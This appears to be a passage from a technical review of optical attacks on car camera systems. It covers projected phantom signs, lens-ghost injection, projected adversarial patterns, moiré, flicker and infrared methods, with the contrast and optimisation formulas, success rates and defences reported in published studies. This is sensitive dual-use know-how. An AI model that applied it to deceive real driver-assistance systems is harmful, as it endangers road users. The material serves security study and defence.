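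The device displayed 69 as 60 and 88 as 80, keeping the first digit and replacing the second with a zero. Rounding to the nearest limit it could recognise would have given 70 and 90. This suggests that the device compared the image of the number with images of limits it could recognise and accepted a close enough match. The pattern is incomplete, because 43 should then have become 40, and the results do not show whether repeated attempts would have given the same readings.

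If this interpretation is right, the device checks that a speed limit is on a list of permitted limits, but not that it suits the road. The list is a weak defence because an attacker can project a number that is on it, as the researchers did in the drone test.

### Projector light and daylight

To test the effect of daylight, the researchers made 20 drives for every hour of the day and counted how often the 630 PRO recognised the projected sign. If they covered all 24 hours, they made 480 drives, far more than in any of the road demonstrations. The device could be fooled at every hour, most often in the evening and at night. Twenty drives per hour are enough to distinguish hours with very different success rates, but not to rank neighbouring hours. For example, ten successes in 20 drives are compatible with a true rate between 27% and 73%.

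The reason for the better results after dark is that a projector can only add light to a surface. Manufacturers state a projector's total output in lumens. The light that reaches each square metre, called illuminance, is measured in lux:

illuminance = lumens ÷ lit area in square metres.

The lit area is the projector's whole frame, including any empty space around the sign. Zhou, Yan and Liu (2024), in *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, give the throw ratio, which is the distance from projector to screen divided by the width of the picture. At a fixed throw ratio, doubling the distance doubles the picture's width and height, so the same light covers four times the area and the illuminance falls to a quarter.

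What the camera needs is a difference between the lit and unlit parts of the surface. A simple measure is

contrast = (projected light + ambient light) ÷ ambient light,

with both kinds of light in lux. A value of 1 means that the picture is invisible. Lovisotto and colleagues use the example of a 2,000-lumen projector, at the lower end of the range for office models, lighting one square metre. It supplies 2,000 lux. They put the ambient light at about 500 lux in an office and 18,000 lux outdoors on a sunny day.

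Suppose street lamps supply 10 lux at night. The contrast is then (2,000 + 10) ÷ 10, or 201, and the picture stands out strongly. If the approaching car's headlights raise the ambient light on the wall to 50 lux, the contrast drops to 41, which is still high. In the office, the contrast would be 5.

In sunshine, the same projector makes the white parts of the sign only 11% brighter than the wall around them, since (2,000 + 18,000) ÷ 18,000 is 1.11. The dark digits cannot be darker than the sunlit wall, because a projector can only add light. Doubling the brightness of that square metre would take 18,000 lumens, an output that Lovisotto and colleagues associate with the kind of equipment used at the London Olympics.

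This calculation seems to conflict with the group's daytime successes against the Mobileye with a portable projector. However, a screen in shade receives much less light than one in direct sun, even at the same hour. Nassi and colleagues give their results by hour and not in lux, so nobody can tell how much contrast the device needed. They add that a better projector might raise the success rate. Ambient light also limits computed patterns, and Zhou and colleagues reached their highest success rate, 100%, indoors in low light.

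The surface also matters, although it does not appear in the contrast formula. Dark asphalt reflects the same small share of the projector's light and the street lamp's, so the ratio between them does not change. But both become faint, and a faint picture is easier to lose in sensor noise or glare from other lights. This is why the group needed to project a brighter picture on the road than on a wall, even at night.

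### Why a screen works better in daylight

A digital billboard produces its own light, so it does not need a pale wall. Sunlight reduces its contrast only through the small part that the screen reflects towards the viewer. The two can be compared by luminance, the light that leaves a surface in the viewer's direction, measured in candelas per square metre.

Suppose a billboard emits 5,000 candelas per square metre and its dark face reflects 5% of the light falling on it. In sunlight of 18,000 lux, the face reflects about 290 candelas per square metre (18,000 × 0.05 ÷ π). The contrast between a white area and a black one is then about 18, compared with 1.11 for the projector on a sunlit wall. A television that emitted 300 candelas per square metre and had the same kind of face would reach only about 2. The brightness and reflectance figures are assumed, but the comparison shows why a billboard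 built for daytime viewing could display a phantom at noon when a portable projector could not.

A billboard can also show dark digits because it can leave parts of the picture unlit. Size and viewing angle still limit the image. A phantom sign in the corner of an advert occupies a small part of the screen, and the camera must resolve it from the road.

### Whether drivers would notice

In *Demo*, the researchers call the stop sign in the advert "hard to perceive", but they reported no test of Mirsky's claim that drivers would not notice it. Vision research suggests that people can recognise pictures shown for much less time than these phantoms. In 2014 the psychologist Mary Potter and her colleagues showed volunteers rapid sequences of six or twelve photographs and asked whether a described scene had been among them. The volunteers did better than chance even when each photograph lasted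 only 13 milliseconds. Other psychologists have disputed that figure, but a phantom of 125 milliseconds lasts nearly ten times as long, and one of 416 milliseconds more than 30 times as long.

Potter's volunteers knew they had a task and were watching the pictures, but a driver has other things to watch. In a 1999 experiment, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to count the passes in a film of a ball game, and about half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit who walked through the players and was in view for several seconds. A driver concentrating on traffic could therefore easily miss a small sign in the corner of an advert.

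These findings make Mirsky's claim plausible for a busy driver, but they do not support the stronger idea that nobody could see the phantom. They also suggest that the claim is more plausible for phantoms in adverts than for those projected at night. In an advert, the picture is already moving, and the next frame immediately replaces the sign. A projector that lights up a dark wall produces a sudden flash where there was nothing before, and the high contrast that helps the camera at night also makes the flash more noticeable to people.

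A fairly simple direct test would be to show drivers in a simulator the same advert with and without the stop sign, then ask them immediately afterwards what they had seen. The answers would show how often a driver could explain why the car braked. They would be less useful for judging whether the driver could prevent the braking, because a phantom that lasts an eighth of a second is gone before most people could move a foot to a pedal.

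## Laboratory experiments with computed patterns and images sent into the lens

The road demonstrations used ordinary pictures that a bystander could recognise. Other researchers, working mostly in laboratories, have tried to mislead a camera without showing people anything recognisable. Some send a picture into the lens, and others project a computed pattern onto a real sign so that a recognition model misreads it. They report success rates of up to 100%, but mostly against research networks, in dim light or at short range.

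### A picture inside a lens ghost

Lens ghosts form because every glass surface in a lens reflects a little light, some of which reaches the sensor in the wrong place. Each ghost is a faint polygon shaped like the camera's aperture. The sun or a lamp produces a ghost of one colour. A projector emits many beams of different colours, and Man and colleagues found in *GhostImage* that several of them can land in the same ghost, forming a small picture.

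The position of a ghost follows from the symmetry of the lens. A round lens is the same in every direction around its axis, so a ghost has to lie on the straight line through the image of the light source and the centre of the picture. When the group moved a torch around in front of a camera, the distances along that line also kept a fixed proportion. If *A* is the position of the light source in the picture, *O* the centre and *G* the ghost, then

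*G* = *O* − (*A* − *O*) ÷ *r*,

where *r* is a constant for each ghost. With *r* = 2, a lamp 300 pixels to the left of the centre produces a ghost 150 pixels to the right. The projector can therefore stand to one side while its picture lands on something else. The light source can even lie outside the frame, in which case the camera records the ghost but not the projector.

Automatic exposure control also plays a part. The group measured how a sheet of white paper darkened in the picture as the projector became brighter, and described the result with a dimming ratio,

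γ = *E* ÷ (*I* + *E*),

where *E* is the ambient light and *I* the projector's light at the camera, both in lux. If the two are equal, γ is one half and the real scene appears half as bright as before. In noon light of 40,000 lux, the projector would have to deliver another 40,000 lux to the camera for the same effect.

Man and colleagues argue that this dimming makes the ghost stand out more, but in their equations γ multiplies the ghost and the scene equally, so exposure control does not change the ratio between them. The ghost stands out because the projector adds light to it. Exposure control keeps the total light within the range that the sensor can record, so that the picture in the ghost does not wash out to white.

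### Creating an object and altering one

A creation attack makes the camera record an object where there is none. An alteration attack lays a ghost over a real object so that the classifier, the network that labels objects, gives it a different label. Alteration is harder because the ghost must cover the object almost exactly, and the object still shows through. The ghost can only add light, so it cannot darken the white letters on a stop sign.

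The simplest version requires no knowledge of the classifier. The attacker shrinks a picture of the desired sign to the few pixels that fit inside a ghost. Man and colleagues tried this in the laboratory with a camera designed for automated driving and a classifier they had trained on eight American road signs. For comparison, they also added the same small pictures to photographs in software.

| Distance | Pattern size in pixels | Creation, in software | Creation, through the lens | Alteration, through the lens |
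|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 32 × 32 | 98% | 41% | 33% |
| 2 m | 16 × 16 | 98% | 36% | 33% |
| 3 m | 8 × 8 | 80% | 34% | 34% |
| 4 m | 4 × 4 | 36% | 15% | 10% |
| 5 m | 2 × 2 | 14% | 10% | 0% |

At 1 m, more than half of the pictures that worked in software failed because of the optics. At 4 and 5 m, the creation results are close to chance. A classifier with eight possible answers that always gave the same one, regardless of the ghost, would still count as fooled in one test out of eight, or 12.5%.

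The patterns shrink with distance because the projector's picture spreads out, so fewer of its pixels enter the small part of the lens that produces the ghost. By this geometry, the pattern's width should be inversely proportional to distance, falling from 32 pixels at 1 m to about 6 at 5 m. The group used only 2 pixels at 5 m, so its results at the longer distances may be worse than the optics required.

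### Computing a pattern that survives the optics

A more capable attacker also knows the classifier's structure and parameters. Instead of shrinking a picture of a sign, this attacker computes the pattern, and does so through a channel model, a set of equations that predicts what the camera will record. For a single pixel, the model of Man and colleagues is

*y* = γ(*ρ I H p* + *x*).

Here *p* is the projected colour (as proportions of red, green and blue), *x* is the real scene and *y* is the colour in the final image. In the model of the optical path, *ρ* sets how strong the ghost is, and the 3 × 3 matrix *H* describes how the projector and camera shift the colours. In a perfect channel, the camera would record *x* + *p*.

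A computer then searches for the pattern Δ, made up of all the projected pixels, that minimises

size(Δ) + *c* × *L*(*y*, *t*).

The loss *L* is low when the classifier scores the attacker's chosen label *t* above every other label, and *c* sets the weight of this goal relative to keeping the projected light weak. The loss depends on *y*, the image after the optics have changed it, and not on the pattern that leaves the projector. A pattern that needs a strong yellow therefore has a high loss if the ghost turns yellow into grey, and the search shifts towards colours that the optics preserve. This camera's ghosts tended towards blue, and the computed patterns were blue as well.

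Recorded colours vary randomly from shot to shot, so during the search the computer averages the classifier's scores over many simulated shots. It also penalises patterns that would require the projector to remove light. The model leaves out blur, although blur is clearly visible in the recorded ghosts. The group notes that success rates stayed high anyway, probably because the patterns consist of a few large blocks of colour, and blur changes these mainly at their edges.

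In software, the computed creation attacks worked every time at every resolution, even with a pattern of 2 × 2 blocks. Through the real lens, they succeeded in all tests at 1 m and somewhat less often further away. The classifier had to choose one of eight signs and could not answer "no sign", which helps explain how four coloured squares could pass for a school sign. An object detector can ignore a patch of coloured light. The group's software tests with ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, also suggest that having few choices made the attack easier. Against an ImageNet classifier, patterns of 15 × 15 blocks or more produced the chosen label almost every time, but the rate fell sharply at 10 × 10 and below.

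### Outdoors and with other cameras

In an outdoor trial, Man and colleagues tried to change the label given to a stop sign at a junction. They placed the camera on the bonnet of a car and the projector on the kerb about 4 m away. All attempts failed at noon, but 51% succeeded at dusk, in 4,000 lux, and 42.9% succeeded at night. These rates were about 30% lower than in the laboratory, partly because the group reused the channel model it had fitted indoors.

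The averages combine false labels with very different success rates. At both dusk and night, every attempt to have the stop sign read as a "yield", "added lane" or "pedestrian crossing" sign succeeded. If the trial used only the stop sign, there were seven possible false labels, and the night result of 42.9% (three sevenths) would mean that these three always worked and the other four never did. An attacker who only wants a car not to stop would need one of the three.

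The attack also worked on other cameras, but less well. A second vehicle camera, with a simpler lens, gave creation rates of 75% at 1 m and 12.5% at 4 m, the latter being the chance level for eight signs. The group had not fitted a new channel model to this camera and could not switch on its automatic exposure. With a Ring home security camera, all tests succeeded at 1 m, but they used only six pictures, displayed on a monitor, and the attacks were untargeted, so any wrong label out of 1,000 counted as a success.

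In most of these tests, the researchers cropped the relevant part out of the camera's image and passed it to the classifier. In a car, an object detector would first have to find that part. The 2020 paper shows one example of this, in which the detector YOLOv3 found and labelled a stop sign in a ghost. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) extended the work to systems that both find and label objects. It again reports success rates of up to 100%, depending on distance, with three cameras, and adds a method for spotting ghosts that overlap a detected object.

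### Pictures that only the sensor records

Lens ghosts form in the glass in front of the sensor, but the sensor can also produce false patterns. Each of its pixels lies behind a red, green or blue filter, in a repeating mosaic called a colour filter array. In the usual layout, the sensor measures red only at every second pixel along a row, and software fills in the rest. If the scene contains stripes almost as fine as that spacing, each measurement falls at a slightly different point on the stripe pattern than the last, and the camera records broad coloured bands, known as moiré, that are not in the scene. *Moiré Attack (MA)* (2021) simulated a camera photographing an LCD screen to compute moiré patterns that make a network output a particular wrong label.

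Zhang and colleagues also cite a moiré injection attack presented in 2024 at ACSAC, a computer security conference. The attack uses the colour filter array to make a hidden traffic sign appear in the camera's image. A person sees only a fine texture, which blends into an even tone from a distance.

This can work, but a moving car makes it difficult. If the camera measures red 0.5 times per pixel and the stripes repeat 0.48 times per pixel, the false bands repeat at the difference, 0.02 times per pixel, so each band is 50 pixels wide. If the car then moves 2% closer, from 50 m to 49 m, the stripes look 2% coarser and repeat 0.4704 times per pixel, and the bands shrink by about a third, to 34 pixels. At 60 km/h, a car covers that metre in 0.06 seconds, or about two frames, whereas the research tracker described earlier needs six. A more elaborate texture might hold its shape for longer than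 simple stripes.

Another weakness is the rolling shutter. Most cameras of this type read the image one row at a time, so a lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice leaves light and dark stripes in the picture. *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes GhostStripe, an attack that uses this effect by lighting a real sign with flickering LEDs. The group's 2024 demonstration paper reports that on a test bed the system misread the sign in the same way in up to 97% of frames as a vehicle passed. To keep the stripes steady, the attacker has to match the flicker to the camera's timing and the vehicle's movement.

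Infrared light is a third way to hide the attack from people. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) describes shining an infrared laser on a stop sign so that a camera without an infrared filter records a pattern and the software may read the sign as a speed limit. Man and colleagues had left infrared out of their own work because a filter easily removes it, but that reason holds only if the manufacturer has fitted one.

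### Patterns projected onto a real sign

Projecting a pattern onto a sign raises the same problem as sending it through a lens, because the surface changes the colours. In SLAP, Lovisotto and colleagues describe the change as

*O* = *F*(*S*, *P*),

where *S* is the colour of the surface, *P* the projected colour and *O* the colour that the camera records. They call the relationship additive, since the projected light joins the light that the surface already reflects. Red paint reflects little green or blue, so on the red part of a stop sign almost every projection produces another shade of red. The white letters can take on a wider range, including blue. The group measured how a sign looked under various colours and trained a small neural network to stand in for *F*.

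Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, a method known as OPAD, write out the steps instead:

*g* = *V M*(*f*) + *b*.

The projector first distorts the brightness of the intended pattern *f*, and *M* describes this distortion. The surface then mixes the colours according to *V*, which differs from pixel to pixel. The camera records the result, *g*, which includes the background light *b*. Each value in *f* must lie between 0 (off) and 1 (full power), so the formula can also be used to find images the projector cannot produce. A bright red shirt is a difficult target because its red is already close to the camera's maximum, and an apple is difficult because it reflects the lamp.

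This limit explains much of OPAD's mixed record. Its main test made 64 attempts to get two classifiers to give four household objects a chosen wrong label, and 31 succeeded. All 16 attempts on a cardigan worked, compared with 8 of 16 on a basketball, 4 on a mug and 3 on a teddy bear. Without the cardigan, the success rate would drop from 48% to 31%, so the overall figure depends as much on the choice of objects as on the method. Modelling each pixel helped in a separate test on a book, where OPAD achieved 10 of 15 chosen labels and an earlier method that corrected the colours of the whole picture at once achieved 3.

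OPAD's road sign results come from demonstrations separate from the 64 attempts. In an outdoor demonstration, the group made a classifier read a metal stop sign as a 30 speed limit. In another, the false reading persisted through a 30-degree change in the camera's position and most changes in its light sensitivity, but not when the sign became too small in the picture.

SLAP tested one sign more thoroughly. Lovisotto and colleagues computed each pattern over many artificial views of a stop sign, with different backgrounds, distances, angles and brightness, so that it would not depend on a single viewpoint. They tried to make four networks miss the sign: the object detectors YOLOv3 and Mask-RCNN and the sign classifiers Gtsrb-CNN and Lisa-CNN. They filmed the sign with a phone from 1 to 12 m away. The table gives the share of frames in which each network missed the sign when the pattern was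 computed for that network.

| Ambient light | YOLOv3 | Mask-RCNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100.0% |
| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

The projector added about 800 lux of white light to the sign. By the contrast formula in the previous section, that gives a contrast of 7.7 in 120 lux of ambient light but only 2.3 in 600 lux, where most of the patterns failed. The group puts sunrise or sunset on a clear day at about 400 lux. The attack is therefore limited to twilight, very dark days and night. Each percentage is based on thousands of frames, but neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so the percentages are less precise than they would be with that many independent frames.

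Mask-RCNN resisted the attacks best. It sometimes recognised a stop sign from its octagonal outline alone, or from a faint reflection in a window. But it needed up to 300 milliseconds for each frame, compared with 22 for YOLOv3, and a car at 60 km/h travels 5 m in 300 milliseconds.

The group also drove towards the sign on a private road shortly before sunset, at 10 to 15 km/h and in about 120 lux. It reused the patterns from the indoor tests. Between 18 and 7 m from the sign, the two classifiers missed it in every frame and the two detectors missed it in more than 77% of frames. The networks processed video recorded by the phone in the car, but neither the phone nor the networks were connected to the car's controls.

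### Defences against computed patterns

All but one of the existing defences gave little protection against SLAP. SentiNet, a method for detecting printed patches, looks for a small area of the image that also causes errors when pasted into other pictures. SLAP changes the whole face of the sign, so there is no such area to find, and SentiNet missed the patterns in 93% to 100% of the frames tested. Another defence randomly resizes and shifts each image slightly before the network processes it. This did not help, because Lovisotto and colleagues had already computed their patterns to survive such changes. At 600 lux, it raised the share of signs that Gtsrb-CNN missed from 13% to 51%.

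The exception was adversarial training, in which a network is trained on altered images with the correct labels. At 120 lux, it cut Lisa-CNN's missed signs from 100% to 0.06% and Gtsrb-CNN's from nearly 100% to 20%. Accuracy on normal signs fell by less than half a percentage point. But at 300 lux, it improved Gtsrb-CNN's results by only 8 percentage points. The group notes that it did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence. The patterns were computed for the original networks, and new ones computed for the retrained networks might work better.

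### Comparison with ordinary phantoms

Unlike an ordinary picture of a sign, a computed pattern depends on knowledge of the model. In the SLAP tests at 120 lux, patterns computed for YOLOv3 hid the sign from Mask-RCNN in 73% of frames but never from Gtsrb-CNN. They hid it from Google Vision, a commercial image recognition service whose workings are secret, in every frame at 120 lux and in 24% at 600 lux. Google Vision is not a driving system, however, and the group left out frames from more than 6 m away because the service missed most of those signs even without an attack. Wang and colleagues' low success rates with printed patches on real cars, described earlier, are a better guide to what happens when an attacker has to guess the model.

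Some results that look like transfer may be ordinary errors. At 600 lux, Gtsrb-CNN missed the sign in 32.5% of frames with the pattern computed for YOLOv3, but in only 7.2% with the pattern computed for Gtsrb-CNN itself. There is no obvious reason for the YOLOv3 pattern to work better, and in brighter light than before, unless Gtsrb-CNN was making mistakes in that video for other reasons.

A pattern on a sign stays in place, and every approaching car sees it from a similar direction, but lens injection requires the attacker to keep a narrow beam on a small, moving lens. A car at 60 km/h moves 56 cm between frames at 30 frames a second. Man and colleagues acknowledge that without accurate tracking, an attacker could inject ghosts only occasionally. Their paper reports no success rate for a moving car.

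Simpler images seem to be less affected by movement. *Rolling Colors*, a 2022 study, used a laser and the camera's rolling shutter to place a coloured stripe over a traffic light in the image. In tests with five cameras, this turned green into red in up to 86.25% of cases, but red into green, the more dangerous error, in at most 30%. The study reports that the attack worked in continuous frames on a moving vehicle more than 40 m away, much further than in any of the ghost tests. Unlike a sign, a stripe doesn't need a recognisable shape, only the right colour in roughly the right place.

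An attack can succeed without working in every frame because a tracker can bridge the gaps, although Zhang and colleagues' scheme classes an attack as inconsistent if it works in fewer than 90% of frames. Tracking can even help an attacker who hides a sign, because a tracker may ignore scattered detections. If a detector found the sign in a random 23% of frames during an approach like the one in the SLAP road test, a tracker that needs six detections in a row would accept the sign in only about 1% of approaches. Real detections are unlikely to be so evenly scattered. Six in a row become much more likely if detections cluster at one distance, as they did for Mask-RCNN, which resisted the attack better close to the sign.

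Light sent straight into the lens works in brighter surroundings than light projected onto a sign. The ghost attack still worked about half the time in 4,000 lux, nearly seven times the level at which most SLAP patterns failed. SLAP projects its patterns onto a sign, which scatters the light in all directions, so only a little of it reaches the camera. Both attacks failed or would fail in full sun, so an ordinary phantom on a bright billboard is more practical at midday.

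People can see projected patterns. Gnanasambandam and colleagues say OPAD cannot be made unnoticeable, because the light has to be strong enough to overcome losses in the projector and on the surface. A SLAP pattern covers a stop sign with coloured blotches, which would look odd but would not prevent a driver from recognising the sign. An ordinary phantom, by contrast, is a false sign that looks real. Lens injection changes nothing in the scene. Man and colleagues argue that pedestrians cannot see the beam because it is so narrow, though a driver sitting close behind the camera might notice stray light on the windscreen.

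### Production systems and newer work

None of the tests of GhostImage, SLAP or OPAD described here used a production driver-assistance system. GhostImage was tested on commercial cameras, but the researchers supplied the software that interpreted the images. Nassi and colleagues drew the same distinction in 2019 between their Mobileye tests and studies that trained a classifier and then attacked it.

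The closest exception among the invisible attacks is *I Can See the Light*, which used infrared lamps to create false traffic lights and objects that people cannot see. It reports that the attack was effective in tests that included a Tesla Model 3 and a commercial automated-driving platform. The camera records infrared as magenta, which suggests that at least some vehicle cameras let in enough of it to affect the image. The lamp's appearance in a camera image does not by itself show that the car would brake, so this result is not equivalent to the Ben-Gurion group's pedestrian test.

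The success rates reported in 2020 and 2021 are now mainly of historical interest. The public networks in those studies date from 2018 or earlier, so the results do not show how often a current model would fail. The optical findings are less dated, because lenses still produce ghosts, red paint still reflects little blue light, and projectors still cannot remove light.

Later work has largely moved towards light that people cannot see. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes projectors as offering full colour and almost pixel-by-pixel precision, but uses infrared instead. OPAD's results suggest that this precision applies more to the projector's output than to the light that reaches the camera. GhostStripe's journal version also appeared in 2025, and the infrared display mentioned in the introduction followed in 2026. VIPA, also from 2026, still studies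 visible projection. Drivers are less likely to notice the newer attacks, but infrared depends on the camera's filter and GhostStripe depends on the camera's timing, while simply projecting a picture of a stop sign depends on neither.

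## Simulations and test vehicles: from a false detection to a driving error

Most of the laboratory experiments end when a network gives the wrong label, but later stages between the camera and the brakes can still stop the error. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites a 2023 study by Ningfei Wang and colleagues, which found that an attack using patterns that hide objects could make a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time and still have no effect on a complete driving system.

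### The steps after detection

For each attack in their survey, Zhang and colleagues drew a graph that starts with the attack, passes through errors in the car's components and ends in a physical result such as braking or a collision. They rated each error by how precisely the attacker controls it, how many frames it lasts and how close to the car it appears. They also stated the conditions under which one error leads to the next. Two experts drew each graph separately, then agreed on a single version.

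Zhang and colleagues' graph for the Ben-Gurion phantom study runs from a false camera detection to an accepted object, a planning error and braking. Its main conditions are that the car relies on its camera alone and that the false object appears close to a moving car. They rate the duration of the error as low, which in their scheme means a single frame, but in the road tests the Tesla needed a sign to last about 416 milliseconds, or 12 frames at 30 a second. The camera-only condition doesn't fit well either, because the Model X that slowed for a projected person also had radar. The graph is therefore better read as a simplified account of how a phantom could cause braking than as a record of what happened in that car.

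Fifteen specialists in vehicle security reviewed graphs for papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represented uncertainty. The reviews covered 13 categories of attack, well under half of the total, and the survey does not specify whether the phantom graph was among those reviewed.

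A tracker can prolong a brief detection error, which helps the attacker. A car braking at 5 metres per second squared, which is firm but short of an emergency stop, loses 7 km/h in 0.4 seconds. If the tracker keeps the object for another two seconds, as the research settings described earlier would, and the planner brakes throughout, the car loses a further 36 km/h. A more cautious planner might stop braking once the camera no longer detects the object.

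Motion prediction can also enlarge an error, because a planner may brake for an object's predicted position. It does not have this effect when a phantom stands still. Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, may even turn prediction off for an object that moves too slowly. A motionless projected pedestrian would then have to appear in or very near the car's path to cause braking.

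The effect of a falsely detected sign depends more on the situation. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers usually demonstrate sign errors with stop signs, whose consequences are obvious, and have studied other signs less. A false limit of 90 km/h changes nothing for a car stuck behind a lorry doing 50. The survey's graph for sign errors also assumes that the car has no map to check the camera against.

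Lane errors go through the fewest steps before they affect the car's driving. In the survey, a false lane marking leads directly to a planning error, without passing through the object tracker or sensor fusion, and the car then leaves the road. But the error has to persist in every frame.

### Links that camera attacks have not tested

The largest gap is the shortage of tests under sensor fusion, and it extends to steps after detection, such as tracking. Most attacks on trackers assume that the car detects objects by camera alone, so their effect on a car with several kinds of sensor is uncertain. Muller and colleagues misled trackers with projected patterns in a 2022 study cited by Zhang and colleagues. Their result shows that light can cause tracking errors, but it does not fill the gap in fusion testing.

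Researchers have also rarely tested whether a wrong label can make a system lose track of an object. Earlier work on making a camera mislabel an object had tested only the detector. Zhang and colleagues also tested tracking and prediction on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, by switching the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's track and started a new one for the supposed motorcycle. The new track was too short for the prediction model to use, so the system no longer predicted where the real car would go.

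This usefully shows how a brief error can grow, and half a second is close to the duration of the phantoms in the Tesla tests. However, the researchers changed the labels in software, so they did not show that projected light could cause the same error. Recorded footage also cannot show what a car would have done next, because the recorded car follows its original route whatever the software outputs.

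The survey cites earlier work in which sustaining a prediction error for six frames was much harder than causing one in a single frame. It describes attacks that combine detection, tracking and prediction errors as underexplored, and calls for tests in complete driving systems.

### False lane lines in front of a small vehicle

The March 2026 experiment in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* traced a phantom's effect through to the steering command. The team used two small research vehicles, a JetRacer and a Yahboom X3, but took its main measurements from the X3. Both ran the same model, a ResNet-18 image network that the team had retrained on pictures of its own track. The model used the lower half of each camera frame to predict a point on the road to aim for, and a simple controller steered in proportion to that point's horizontal position. The experiment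 compared several attacks on this single model.

In each 13-second run, the vehicle drove normally for five seconds and then under attack for eight. For the phantom attack, a projector at the point the vehicle would reach after five seconds cast false lane lines onto the track. The researchers made ten runs for each attack and measured how far the steering command differed from its average in runs without an attack.

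The other attacks took place inside the vehicle's software. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes a single calculated change to the pixels to increase the model's error, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does this repeatedly in small steps. The team also added noise to the camera image, replaced it with an artificial road, delayed or dropped frames, and overrode the steering command.

| Condition | Mean steering deviation | Standard deviation |
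|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Delayed frames | 0.067 | 0.029 |
| Dropped frames | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Noise in the image | 0.196 | 0.048 |
| FGSM | 0.272 | 0.113 |
| Projected lane lines | 0.274 | 0.125 |
| Artificial road image | 0.342 | 0.072 |
| PGD | 0.419 | 0.163 |
| Overridden steering command | 0.723 | 0.708 |

The projected lines changed the steering by about 15 times the normal variation and ranked fourth of the eight attacks. The study does not give a unit, but the steering command appears from its log to be the horizontal position of the target point with the sign reversed. If that position runs from −1 at the left edge of the picture to 1 at the right, as is common, the lines moved the target point by about a seventh of the picture's width.

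The researchers warn against treating the figures as a ranking of severity, because the attacks target different parts of the system. The chosen settings also affect the order. An attacker who overrides the steering command can pick almost any value, so the 0.723 largely reflects that choice. The FGSM setting was also unusually strong, allowing each colour value to shift by more than a fifth of its full range, which a person would easily see. The phantom therefore matched a heavy digital disturbance, although the digital attacker needed access to the vehicle's computer and complete knowledge of the model.

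Ten runs give only a rough estimate. The study reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.226 to 0.322 for the phantom, but its stated method and standard deviation give a wider one, from about 0.18 to 0.36. The phantom clearly affected the steering, but the data don't show whether its effect differed from FGSM's, and they provide only weak evidence that PGD had a larger effect than the phantom.

PGD also slowed the computer, cutting the frame rate by 68.5%, while the phantom had little effect on speed or computing load. The researchers suggest that a monitoring system could use these differences to identify the type of attack. This would probably work for PGD but is less promising for phantoms, since an ordinary bend in the road also changes the steering without slowing the computer.

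It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the pattern, since bright light on the track might disturb the model by itself. Projecting a plain white rectangle would test this. The study lists sham attacks among its controls but does not report their results. It also does not give the size of the lit area. At 1 to 2 metres per second, the vehicle would travel 8 to 16 m during the attack. If it passed the false lines before the attack ended, the average understates their effect while they were in view.

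A changed steering command is not yet a lane departure, and the researchers did not measure the vehicle's actual path. For a full-size car that starts out driving straight, the sideways distance is roughly

distance = ½ × sideways acceleration × time².

At a gentle sideways acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, a steering error that lasts 0.4 seconds moves the car 8 cm. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 85 cm on each side, so it would take 1.3 seconds to reach the line. After a shorter error, the car would still be pointing slightly the wrong way, but the system could use the real lane markings to steer it back. The eight-second projection is therefore much stronger evidence that lasting false lines are dangerous than that split-second ones are.

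### Signs that a car remembers

A brief phantom is more likely to work if the car retains a sign after it disappears, as three of the four production cars that Wang and colleagues tested did. A one-second display was enough in every attempt with those three. The fourth car no longer retained the sign after 20 seconds, even when it had been displayed for three seconds. The researchers tested no display shorter than one second, so they did not establish that any of these cars would retain a split-second phantom.

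Memory matters especially for speed limits, because the three cars that read them showed a new limit only as they passed the sign. Suppose a car at 60 km/h can first read a sign from 50 m away, three seconds before reaching it, and needs 0.6 seconds to store it. If an attacker shows a false sign for only those first 0.6 seconds, it disappears when the car is 40 m away. A tracker that keeps objects for two seconds would drop the sign about 7 m before the car reached its position, so the display would never change. A car with sign memory would show the false limit when it passed that point.

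To compare this with hiding a real sign, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If *d* is the distance from which the car can read the sign, *v* its speed and *t* the time it needs, the number of stretches is

*m* = *d* ÷ (*v* × *t*).

In the example, *m* is 50 ÷ (16.7 × 0.6), or 5. Suppose each attack has a 50% chance of working in any one stretch. The false sign, shown only once, enters the car's memory half the time. The hiding attack must work in all five stretches, so it succeeds only 3% of the time (0.5<sup>5</sup>), and would need an 87% chance in each stretch to match the single flash. A false sign shown for the whole approach would have five chances and would succeed 97% of the time (1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>).

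These figures assume that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next. But the same sign in the same light may fool a car in every stretch or in none, in which case the hiding attack would also work half the time. Wang and colleagues' road results suggest this, because each of their 30 combinations worked either in all three runs or in none. The advantage of a false sign is probably smaller than the formula suggests, but memory can't make it easier to hide a real one.

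The researchers also applied their formulas to two earlier printed attacks, a hiding attack and a false sign, using road speeds of 25 to 35 mph and detections stored for up to one second. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the hiding attack worked in 87.1% of frames, about three times the rate for the false sign. After accounting for stored detections, the researchers estimated success rates of 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for the false sign. Against other detectors, the estimates were 12.4% and 64.2%. These estimates come from research detectors because the four cars were tested only with hiding attacks.

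Memory also makes defence harder, because the car can store a false sign after a single missed detection. If a phantom detector has a 90% chance of catching a lasting false sign in each stretch, it has only a 59% chance of catching it in all five, again assuming independence.

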